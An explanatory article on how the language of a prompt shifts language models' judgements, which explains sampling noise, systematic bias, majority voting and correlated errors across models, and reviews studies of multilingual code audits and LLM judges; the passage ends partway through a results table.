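# How the language of a prompt changes AI models' judgements, and how to detect systematic bias

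## What does it mean for a model's answer to depend on language?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Developers train it on very large collections of writing in many languages, so one model can take a request in English, Chinese or Arabic and reply in any of them. Besides using these models to write, people ask them to make judgements, such as whether a piece of software is safe, whether an essay should pass, or whether someone in a quarrel behaved badly. The model's judgement can change with the language of the request, even when the case is the same.

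Suppose an engineer asks a model, in English, whether each file in a folder of code looks suspicious. A colleague then asks the same question in Chinese, using the same model and files, and some of the verdicts differ. They would need to find out whether the language caused the differences and, if so, whether one language produces worse verdicts. *What's in America's Code?*, a study of AI coding models by the consultancy Booz Allen, included a similar task, in which models searched a small web application for security flaws that the testers had planted. The testers gave the instruction in both English and Chinese, but the firm's published findings rest only on the English prompts.

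### One prompt, many possible answers

A model holds no fixed answer to the engineer's question. It works with tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token it could produce next, and a function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random, so that likelier tokens come up more often, adds it to the text and starts again. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a setting called temperature controls this weighted draw. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

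pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If a verdict is a single token, "yes" or "no", and the score of "yes" is higher by 1, the probability of "yes" is about 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. The probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. At exactly 0, the software skips the random draw and always takes the highest-scoring token.

At any temperature above 0, then, a prompt has a distribution of possible answers, and a run samples one answer from it. Booz Allen criticises companies that test a model with one run per prompt, because they observe only "one sample from the distribution". The conference abstract *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* makes a similar criticism of research, where evaluators often treat models as if the same input always gave the same output.

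Many testers set the temperature to 0 for this reason, which removes most, but not all, of the variation. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. When the researchers installed routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

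Rounding matters most when the model gives its top options similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of processor and found negligible effects near 0 and 1 but significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, likewise predicts that the variation remaining at temperature 0 will affect only the few items on which two options are almost equally likely. Rounding has a greater effect on models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a tiny rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning and the final accuracy.

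A repeatable answer can still be wrong. If a file contains a flaw but the model gives "no" a probability of 60%, it will answer "no" every time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it would answer "yes" in about two runs out of five, which would at least show the engineer that the file is a close call. Seryakov, a former particle physicist, compares using temperature 0 to studying a coin by flipping it once in an essay on measurement error in AI research.

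In his own experiment, he had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, play a poker hand 400 times against each of ten named opponents. At temperature 0.7, the model raised more often against some names than against others. At temperature 1, different names affected how often it raised, and some effects reversed direction. The experiment covers only one small model and one card game, but it gives a tester who finds a language effect at one temperature some reason to check it at another.

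Testers cannot always choose the temperature. According to an error message that a developer quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, the model accepts only the default value of 1, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the sampling settings as removed from Claude Sonnet 5. With such models, testers have to rely on repeated runs.

### Four places where language enters

"We tested the model in Chinese" is ambiguous. In the code review, Chinese could be the language of the instruction, the words in the code files, the reasoning the model writes before its verdict, or the verdict itself. A tester who switches all four at once cannot tell which of them affected the model's judgement.

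"Prompt language" here means the language of the instruction, which can differ from the language of the rest of the prompt. *LinguaMap* (2026) divides a prompt into a preamble that frames the task, an instruction, and a question, and mixes languages among them, for instance by putting an English instruction before an Arabic question.

The material a model judges has its own language, even when that material is code. Programmers write comments (notes that the computer ignores), name the parts of a program, and include text for the program to display. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, call code non-English if any of these contains a language other than English, and note that such code often mixes languages. Models also produce such mixtures. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual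 Prompts* (2026) found that when programs were requested in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian, the names in the code were almost always in English. Comments in the Python programs were mostly in the language of the request for Chinese and Spanish, but mostly in English for Hindi and Italian.

A test can change the language of the material alone and keep the instruction the same. *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026) tests whether the language of code comments affects how well models convert a program from one programming language to another, by translating only the comments in 500 Java and Python samples into Japanese, French and Chinese. A fixed English instruction with material in several languages is common when one model grades another's answers. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) warns that the resulting scores may reflect both the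 quality of the answers and the grading model's own sensitivity to language.

The language of the reasoning is easier to overlook because a tester may never read the reasoning. It can differ from the language of the prompt. *HealMed* (2026) found visible reasoning in seven of a medical model's answers to Thai questions, and in all seven it was mainly in English. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, reasoned partly in Russian when the prompt was in Kazakh, which the researchers noticed only because one of them is fluent in both languages. These samples are small, but they show that a Chinese prompt does not guarantee Chinese reasoning.

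Two experiments separated the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning's language by testing every combination of the two. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 advise a fictional nuclear power that was already winning a contest and had no need to strike. With an English prompt and English reasoning, the model chose to launch in 93% of runs. When it was told to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, the rate was 37%. A Japanese prompt with English reasoning gave 80%, and with only 30 runs per combination, that drop from 93% could be chance. Japanese for both gave 7%. However, the instruction to reason in a particular language also had a large effect. Without it, the English launch rate was 40%, so these percentages do not describe ordinary use.

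In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) took the same approach to nearly 1,900 everyday moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. Across nine models, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of "acted wrongly" verdicts by about 7 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the dilemma shifted it by about 3.5. Some models often ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese text, but the reasoning language still had the larger effect when the researchers kept only the models that mostly followed it. The instruction controls the text that a model writes, not the computation behind it, and Li and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

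A model's answer can be in a different language from everything before it. Nguyen and Tieu (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, put 68 questions to five models in English and Norwegian and asked for replies in each language. English replies were 37% shorter on average when the prompt was in Norwegian than when it was in English. This comparison doesn't measure judgements, but it does show an effect of the prompt language with the answer language held constant. An answer can also be correct without being in the right language, and vice versa, which is why *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores the language of the reasoning, the language of the answer and the accuracy separately.

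In all of these studies, "language" means a natural language, one that people speak. Research on software security often uses the word to mean a programming language. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025) use "multilingual" to refer to the seven programming languages they tested models on: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. They also deleted the comments from the code before the test, which removed much of its natural language. Their results are useful to someone choosing a tool for Python, but have no bearing on whether that person should write prompts in English or Chinese.

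### Noise, bias and prejudice

Some of the disagreements between the English and the Chinese review would have appeared if the engineer had asked twice in English. These come from random noise, the variation between runs of the same prompt, which averages towards zero over many runs. Systematic bias is a consistent departure in one direction, either from the correct answer or from the answer under another condition. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction. Bias distorts a result systematically, whereas a random error may distort it on one occasion but "balances out on the average".

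Seryakov illustrates the point with a ruler. Someone who measures the side of a cube several times gets slightly different readings, and the average of many readings is better than any one of them. But he once bought two rulers whose centimetres differed in length, and averaging any number of readings from the wrong ruler would not remove the error it introduces.

In the code review example, let p(English) be the share of runs in which the model flags a given file, over a very large number of runs in English, and let p(Chinese) be the same share in Chinese. Results vary from run to run within each language, and this variation is noise. The difference p(Chinese) − p(English) is the effect of language on that one file. More runs give a more precise estimate of this effect but don't remove it. If the differences tend to go in the same direction across many files, the model has a systematic bias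 between the two languages.

The direction of changes matters because opposite changes can cancel out. In Li and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas, changing the language of the dilemma reversed about as many verdicts as changing the language of the reasoning did, and more for some models. Yet it shifted the overall share of harsh verdicts only half as much, so more of its reversals towards harshness and leniency must have offset one another. Counting changed verdicts would not reveal this difference. Some of the reversals may be noise, since each model answered each dilemma only once per condition.

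None of this implies prejudice. In everyday speech, a biased judge is one who dislikes a group of people, and US law has its own concepts of bias, such as a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish these meanings from the statistical one and note that statistical bias can arise without discriminatory intent, for example when a system is trained on one type of data and then used on another. They also think the statistical sense is too narrow to cover all the harm AI systems can do. Statistical bias can still disadvantage a group of people. A model that overlooked more flaws when asked in Chinese would serve Chinese-speaking engineers worse, whatever the reason.

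### Difference and error

A difference between languages is an error only if the question has a correct answer. Whether a file "looks suspicious" is partly a matter of opinion, but testers can be sure that it contains a particular flaw if they planted the flaw themselves, as Booz Allen did. If the English verdict on such a file is "yes" and the Chinese verdict is "no", one of them is wrong, and testers have to check the known answer to tell which. They also have to check it when the verdicts agree, because a model can overlook the same flaw in both languages. If Chinese prompts produce more flags overall, the same check shows whether the extra flags are real flaws or false alarms.

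Many other judgements have no agreed answer. In one dilemma used by Li and colleagues, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. The researchers compared the models with the votes of Reddit users, but they describe those votes as the norm of one self-selected community. They add that bilingual people also judge moral cases differently in a foreign language, so the shift may not be a malfunction.

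Touchent designed the nuclear game so that launching always guarantees victory at no risk. The restraint that appeared in Japanese is therefore a mistake under the game's rules, but the better choice by most people's morals. In cases like these, a tester can show that the verdict depends on the language, and by how much, but would need a standard from outside the test to call either version biased against the truth.

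### Who is affected

Language dependence most directly affects people who use a model in a language its testers did not use. Li and colleagues observe that most users of language models are not English speakers, while most safety evaluation takes place in English. These users are unlikely to notice a problem, because someone who asks about a file in Chinese sees only the Chinese verdict and has no reason to suppose that the English one would differ.

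Organisations that test in one language and deploy in many have the same problem on a larger scale. If a company approves a code-review model after testing it only in English and then gives it to offices that work in other languages, it doesn't know how the model will behave there. Touchent warns that English-only tests can miss safeguards as well as risks. The language varies in the code under review as well as in the instructions. According to research that Katzy and colleagues review, German comments and names are much more common in companies' private code than in public projects, and Chinese and Korean are becoming more common in public code.

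## Why does repeated sampling remove noise but leave bias?

An engineer who gets different reviews in English and Chinese could ask every question many times in each language and average the answers. This removes the random noise but not the systematic bias, as a short calculation shows.

### The error of an average

Suppose a model gives each file a severity score, and the correct score for one file is θ. The score from run j is

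xⱼ = θ + b + eⱼ

Here b is the bias, which is the same in every run, and eⱼ is the noise, which differs between runs and averages zero. The noise has variance σ² (the average of its squared values) and standard deviation σ. Averaging k runs gives

x̄ = θ + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

The error of this average is b plus the average noise. Squaring it produces b², the square of the average noise, and twice the product of b and the average noise. That product is zero on average, because the noise is. If the runs are independent, the square of the average noise comes to σ²/k. Therefore

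expected squared error = b² + σ²/k

Averaging more runs shrinks the variance term, σ²/k, but doesn't change the squared bias, b². If the bias is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the typical error with one run (the square root of the expected squared error) is √(0.01 + 0.25), or 0.51. It falls to 0.14 with 25 runs and 0.11 with 100, but it can't fall below 0.10 however many runs are averaged.

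In Seryakov's ruler example, b is the error that the markings cause. If the centimetre marks stand 2% too close together, a 20 cm edge measures about 20.4 cm on average, however many readings someone takes. Seryakov advises varying whatever should not matter and checking whether the result changes. If it does, the experimenter can add the size of the change to the stated uncertainty or limit the conclusion to the conditions tested.

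### More files or more runs

A test normally covers many items, and they differ in difficulty. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, describe a test as a draw in two stages. Each item has its own probability of a correct answer, which comes from a population with mean μ and variance τ². Each run on that item is then right with that probability. For n items and k runs per item, they derive

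variance of the test score = τ²/n + (μ − μ² − τ²)/(nk)

The item variance, τ², matters because a different sample of items would have been easier or harder. Only increasing the number of items, n, reduces its contribution. The run variance, μ − μ² − τ², comes from the random draw of each answer, and increasing either n or the number of runs per item, k, reduces its contribution.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on average and τ² is 0.09, so the run variance is 0.15. With 100 items and one run each, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from the value that unlimited items and runs would give) is 4.9 percentage points. Ten runs per item lower it to 3.2 points, and unlimited runs lower it to 3.0. Running 1,000 different items once each takes as many calls to the model as running 100 items ten times each, but lowers the standard error to 1.5 points. If more items are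 available, adding them is usually better than adding runs.

Zhang and colleagues ran four open models 50 times on each question of four benchmarks. On MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems, the best and worst single runs of Llama 3.1 70B were 5.4 points apart. The standard error was 1.8 points with a single answer per question at temperature 0, and 1.4 points with 50 sampled runs. Nearly all of the remaining error came from differences between questions, so another 50 runs would hardly have changed it.

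Bias appears nowhere in the variance formula, because variance measures only the scatter of a score around its own average. The full error of a test score is

expected squared error = bias² + item variance/n + run variance/(nk)

Adding items therefore doesn't remove a bias that the items share. *CyclicJudge* (2026) makes this point about LLM judges, language models that grade or compare texts: a judge that is consistently lenient or strict stays that way when more test scenarios and generated answers are added.

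In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared answers from pairs of AI systems. The study counted how many verdicts each judge needed before it favoured the system that human voters favoured. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs. GPT-6 Luna did not reach agreement with the voters on 16 pairs at any sample size tested, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not on 8. On those pairs, the judge either favoured the other system or was too evenly divided for 100 verdicts to show which it favoured. Because the human votes are preferences, the study measures how far judges depart from people's taste rather than from facts.

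Seryakov's poker experiment shows that many runs on few items can mislead. He began with one male and one female opponent name, found a significant difference in how the model played, and concluded that the model was sexist. When he tried ten names, the differences depended on the particular names, not on gender. More runs with the original two names would have made the mistaken conclusion look better supported.

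### Persistent errors and a lean

Two different patterns can remain after repeated sampling. Suppose two models each judge the same 200 files. With the first model, a Chinese prompt raises the probability of a flag by 0.1 on every file. With the second, it raises the probability by 0.3 on 100 files and lowers it by 0.3 on the other 100. The second model has no overall lean, but the prompt language affects its verdict on each file more strongly than it affects the first model's. Counting only the total number of flags would reveal the first model's lean but miss the second model's larger changes on individual files.

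Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both patterns. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as how much coffee people drank at a conference, and collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models. They split the error of each answer into three parts: the model's overall lean μ, an error specific to the item that recurs in every run, and a remainder that varies from run to run. If A is the variance of the item-specific errors and B the variance between runs on one item, the average of N answers to an item has

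expected squared error = μ² + A + B/N

The item-specific part accounted for about 91% of the error variance in the median model. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had been unbiased on each item, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79%. Letting copies of a model discuss their answers for three rounds cut the disagreement among them by 93% but left the item-specific error unchanged.

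An overall lean is also easier to correct than errors on particular items. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a simple linear adjustment to questions with known answers and applied it to other questions. This removed the overall lean but left the item-specific variance unchanged. A single adjustment can shift all the answers up or down, but correcting an error on a particular item requires information about that item.

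How much a persistent error matters depends on what someone wants to know. If a tester estimates the average effect of language over n files, the item-specific errors partly cancel and add only A/n to the squared error of that average, but the lean still adds the full μ². If an engineer needs the right verdict on one particular file, the item-specific error doesn't cancel, so the squared error includes both A and μ² in full.

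The 91% figure may not apply to code review, because the study tested small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that estimated quantities without extended reasoning. The decomposition applies to any repeated judgement.

### Voting can widen a gap between languages

Averaging leaves a gap between two languages at its true size. Majority voting can enlarge it. If a model flags a file with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the probability that a majority of k runs flag it, for odd k, is

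P(majority flags) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of k. As Liu (2026) explains in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, repetition favours whichever answer is already more likely. Above one half, voting moves the probability towards 1, and below one half it moves it towards 0.

Suppose a file contains a flaw, and the model flags it with probability 0.7 when prompted in English and 0.4 when prompted in Chinese. These probabilities are invented, but the rest of the example follows from the formula.

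| Votes in each language | Flagged in English | Flagged in Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 52 points |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 83 points |

The engineer who asks 25 times in Chinese is more careful than a colleague who asks once, but is also much more likely to miss the flaw.

Voting can also hide a gap between languages. If the model flagged a file with probability 0.9 in English and 0.7 in Chinese, a majority vote over 25 runs would flag it almost always in English and 98% of the time in Chinese, shrinking the gap from 20 points to about 2. A tester measuring the effect of language should therefore record the share of runs that flag each file, even if the finished tool will report only the majority.

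When a model is right more than half the time on some items and less than half the time on others, adding votes can raise its accuracy on the whole test at first and then lower it. In one of Liu's examples, a model is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the items and 0.3 on the rest. A single run is right 60% of the time and a majority of five is right 63% of the time. As more votes are added, accuracy falls back toward 60%, because the majority answer becomes almost always right on the easier items and almost always wrong on the harder ones.

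Questions with more than two possible answers are riskier still, because a wrong answer can win with less than half the votes. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that the most common answer can then be wrong even though the model regularly produces an acceptable one. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which tested two small models on 198 hard science problems, voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because large gains on a few problems outweighed the losses on most.

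Taking more votes makes a model's majority verdict more stable but doesn't remove any bias in it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 11 votes were enough to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. But for one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, the majority of 50 was itself biased. It favoured the answer the model read first on 21 of the 29 tasks, and an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 40. The other judge's majority favoured the first answer on 17 tasks, which is well within chance.

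### How much is one more vote worth?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a jury's majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently. Repeated runs of one model do not err independently across a set of files, because the model tends to misjudge the same files in each run.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 when an error in one run gives no clue to whether another run will be wrong on the same item, and 1 when all runs are wrong on exactly the same items. Errors can be correlated even when each run is sampled randomly. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, different runs' deviations from the model's average on an item were almost uncorrelated. The errors were correlated because all the runs shared that average, which was usually far from the truth.

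The number of votes that correlated answers are worth follows from a comparison of variances. If each vote has variance σ² and every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the average of k votes has variance

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

An average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between votes, ρ, is 0.5, nine votes are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. As the number of votes grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of votes with that correlation would be equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

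This number measures how steady the vote is, not how accurate it is. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that correlation permanently limits majority accuracy only if shared difficulties push the voters below an even chance of being right. If the model judges even each hard file correctly in more than half of its runs, enough votes will get every file right. The limit comes from files that the model usually gets wrong.

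To predict the accuracy of a jury, one needs to know how the probability of a correct answer varies across items. The beta-binomial model supplies a simple description. For each item it draws a probability q from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and then lets k runs vote independently with that probability. If p is the accuracy of a single vote, the two parameters of the curve are

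α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

The accuracy of the jury is then

P(majority is right) = Σ C(k, j) × B(α + j, β + k − j) / B(α, β), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. When ρ is near 0, s is very large and every item has nearly the same q, so the formula reduces to ordinary voting. When ρ is near 1, s is tiny and almost every q lies close to 0 or 1. The runs then nearly always agree, and additional votes change almost nothing.

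*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this model on LLM judges that chose the better of two answers. It sampled the same judge repeatedly at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges. The correlation between votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. By the formula above, five votes from a Qwen3 judge are worth about 1.04 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax judge about 1.3.

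The smallest Qwen3 judge had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. Because a single vote was right less than half the time, five independent votes with the same accuracy on every item would have lowered accuracy to about 0.43. Instead it rose by 0.019, or about eight comparisons. Across the juries on LLMBar, the median error in predicted accuracy was 0.078 when assuming independence and 0.008 with the beta-binomial model. Because ρ was estimated from the same votes, these errors show how well the model describes the juries, not how well it would predict new data.

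High correlation also weakens the common rule of thumb that an answer is probably right if several runs agree on it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with a reasoning mode on and off, using nearly 75,000 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. So if a reasoning model gives the same verdict five times in Chinese, all five may reflect the same mistake.

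### Do different models make different mistakes?

If one model repeats its own errors, a tester might instead ask several models from different companies. This helps only if the models make their errors on different items.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three collections about how short texts relate to each other, for example whether one sentence follows from another. Their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 human annotators per question. On the main collection, MNLI, the average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. With the same average correlation, any number of models would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes.

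Kohli then simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the questions, while independent judges would almost never all have agreed on a wrong answer. Some of those errors may be due to the answer key, since people disagreed about many of the questions. However, the correlation was just as high on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with a fixed key.

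The second study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

| Test | Source | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
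|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Kohli | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | Kohli | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | Kohli | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | Kohli | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | Manrique and colleagues | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, because a tester needs the answer key to know which model is best. In the Colombian test, the 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. Taking the vote would therefore have been a better choice than picking a model blindly. Even so, 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%, so correlated errors removed most of the gain that voting could have given.

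Manrique and colleagues report that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because each question had only three wrong options, but other evidence also suggests that models make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

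Choosing models from different companies is a weak safeguard. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini first at 0.603. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real fall in correlation can achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

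p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, they will both accept the same false claim 1% of the time when their errors are independent, 3.3% when the correlation between their errors is 0.26, and 4.2% when it is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues, who used open models' internal activity to classify claims, found a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

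Using diverse models can still help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for how differently they seemed to produce answers. On all ten benchmarks, these groups gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. The reductions were modest, between 0.2 and 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

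These studies show that models from different companies often share errors. None of them put the same questions to a panel in two languages, so they don't show whether the shared errors include those caused by changing the prompt language. If most models miss more flaws in Chinese, a Chinese-language panel will miss them too.

### What repetition is good for

Repeated sampling cannot remove a bias, but it can reveal a small, consistent difference between languages that is easy to miss in the noise of single runs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) used millions of answers to individual questions to measure how much averaging helps.

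Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. These correspond to run variance and item variance, but Wang measures them on the difference between two models that answer the same questions. This paired comparison cancels much of the data noise, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Prediction noise doesn't cancel, and it was larger than data noise on most benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it was about twice as large.

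Averaging therefore makes paired comparisons much more sensitive. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and with one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models must differ by about 12 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain was greater still on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, for two versions of a model that Wang followed through training. Data noise there was about a sixth of prediction noise, so averaging 36 answers per task could reveal differences about a quarter as large as those detectable with one answer per task.

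Wang compared models and not languages, but one model answering the same files in English and Chinese fits the paired design closely. For n files and k runs in each language, the variance of the average difference is

(variance of the language effect across files)/n + (English run variance + Chinese run variance)/(nk)

Suppose a Chinese prompt lowers the probability that a model flags a file by 5 percentage points on average. Suppose also that this effect has a variance of 0.02 across 200 files, and that repeated runs on the same file have a variance of 0.2 in each language. With one run per file, the standard error is 4.6 points, about as large as the effect. Ten runs per file reduce it to 1.7 points, which is small enough to distinguish the effect from noise. The advice to prefer more items over more runs therefore has an exception. When there are few items and the verdicts vary a lot between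 runs, adding runs is often the easiest way to find a language effect.

Wang points out that if one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 61%, enough runs will establish the difference, although a majority vote across runs would bring both models to 100%. Similarly, with enough runs a tester can detect a language effect too small to alter any decision, so besides testing for significance, the tester has to judge how large a difference matters.

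## Does a model flag suspicious code differently in another language?

Very little published research tests this directly, by giving a model the same code and the same audit instruction in two natural languages and counting both the flaws it finds and the sound code it wrongly flags. Booz Allen has run such an experiment but has not published the comparison. The other evidence comes from related tasks, such as checking software against its requirements, writing programs from prompts in several languages, and reviewing code under different English instructions. This related evidence gives good reason to expect that language can change a model's verdicts on code, but it doesn't show how often a Chinese prompt makes a model miss a security flaw.

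### Booz Allen's audit task

In May 2026, Booz Allen tested four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. It asked the models, in English and Mandarin, to write new programs, add features to existing ones and audit code. It also varied the description of the user, for example by adding that the code was for a US federal agency, and repeated key tests up to 15 times.

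For the audit, the testers built a web application of about 700 lines in 13 files and planted 10 flaws in it. According to the technical appendix, they instructed the model to give the file, severity, description and recommended fix for each finding. This format is good for comparing languages because the descriptions let the testers check whether the model found a planted flaw or only gave a vague warning about the right file.

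The published findings all come from the English prompts and cover the security of the code that models wrote and the requests they refused. As of late November 2026, Booz Allen's web page on the study, *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, still gave no Mandarin results. In a webinar transcript on that page, a speaker says the team controlled for language because Mandarin and English affect token use differently. That may keep language from distorting the other comparisons, but it doesn't show how language affected the audits.

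Even if the Mandarin results are published, they may not settle the question. Booz Allen lists five models, eight tasks, 27 descriptions of the user and two languages, which make 2,160 combinations. The whole study had 3,389 runs, so most combinations can't have had many repeats. The audit also has only 10 flaws. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of 200 files, the language effect has a variance of 0.02 across flaws and repeated runs have a variance of 0.2 in each language. With 15 runs per language, the standard error of the difference in hit rates would be 6.8 percentage points, so the rates would have to differ by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Unlimited runs would reduce that only to about 9 points, because the test would still cover 10 flaws in one application.

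Models refused so many requests that the testers scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. If a model refuses more often in one language, the remaining runs in the two languages may not cover comparable tasks. A tester should report refusals separately for each language rather than silently dropping them or counting them as clean verdicts.

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services. The firm also recommends that the US government ban the Chinese models it tested. Its commercial interest is a reason to want the full audit results and an independent replication, though it doesn't make the firm's measurements wrong.

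In one published security test, Cloudflare (2026) varied the language of the comments in 100 malicious scripts, but not the language of the instruction. This changed the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points, with some models detecting more and others fewer. The test included no benign scripts.

### A software judge in five languages

The closest published test of changing the instruction's language concerns software quality, not security. In *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) used an LLM judge that searches a software project's files and decides whether the project meets each of its requirements. Three systems of AI agents had each attempted the same 55 development tasks, which have 365 requirements in total. The researchers translated the judge's instructions and the requirements from English into Arabic, Turkish, Chinese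 and Hindi, and native speakers reviewed the translations. Six models served as the judge, for a total of 4,950 runs.

The projects were the same in every language, but the share of requirements that the judges passed was not. These are the results for four of the six models:

| Prompt language | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.7% | 35.2% | 9.1% | 17.7% |
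| Arabic | 26.2% | 51.7% | 18.4% | 14.5% |
| Turkish | 40.5% | 40.3% | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 36.7% | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| Hindi | 44.0% | 53.2% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

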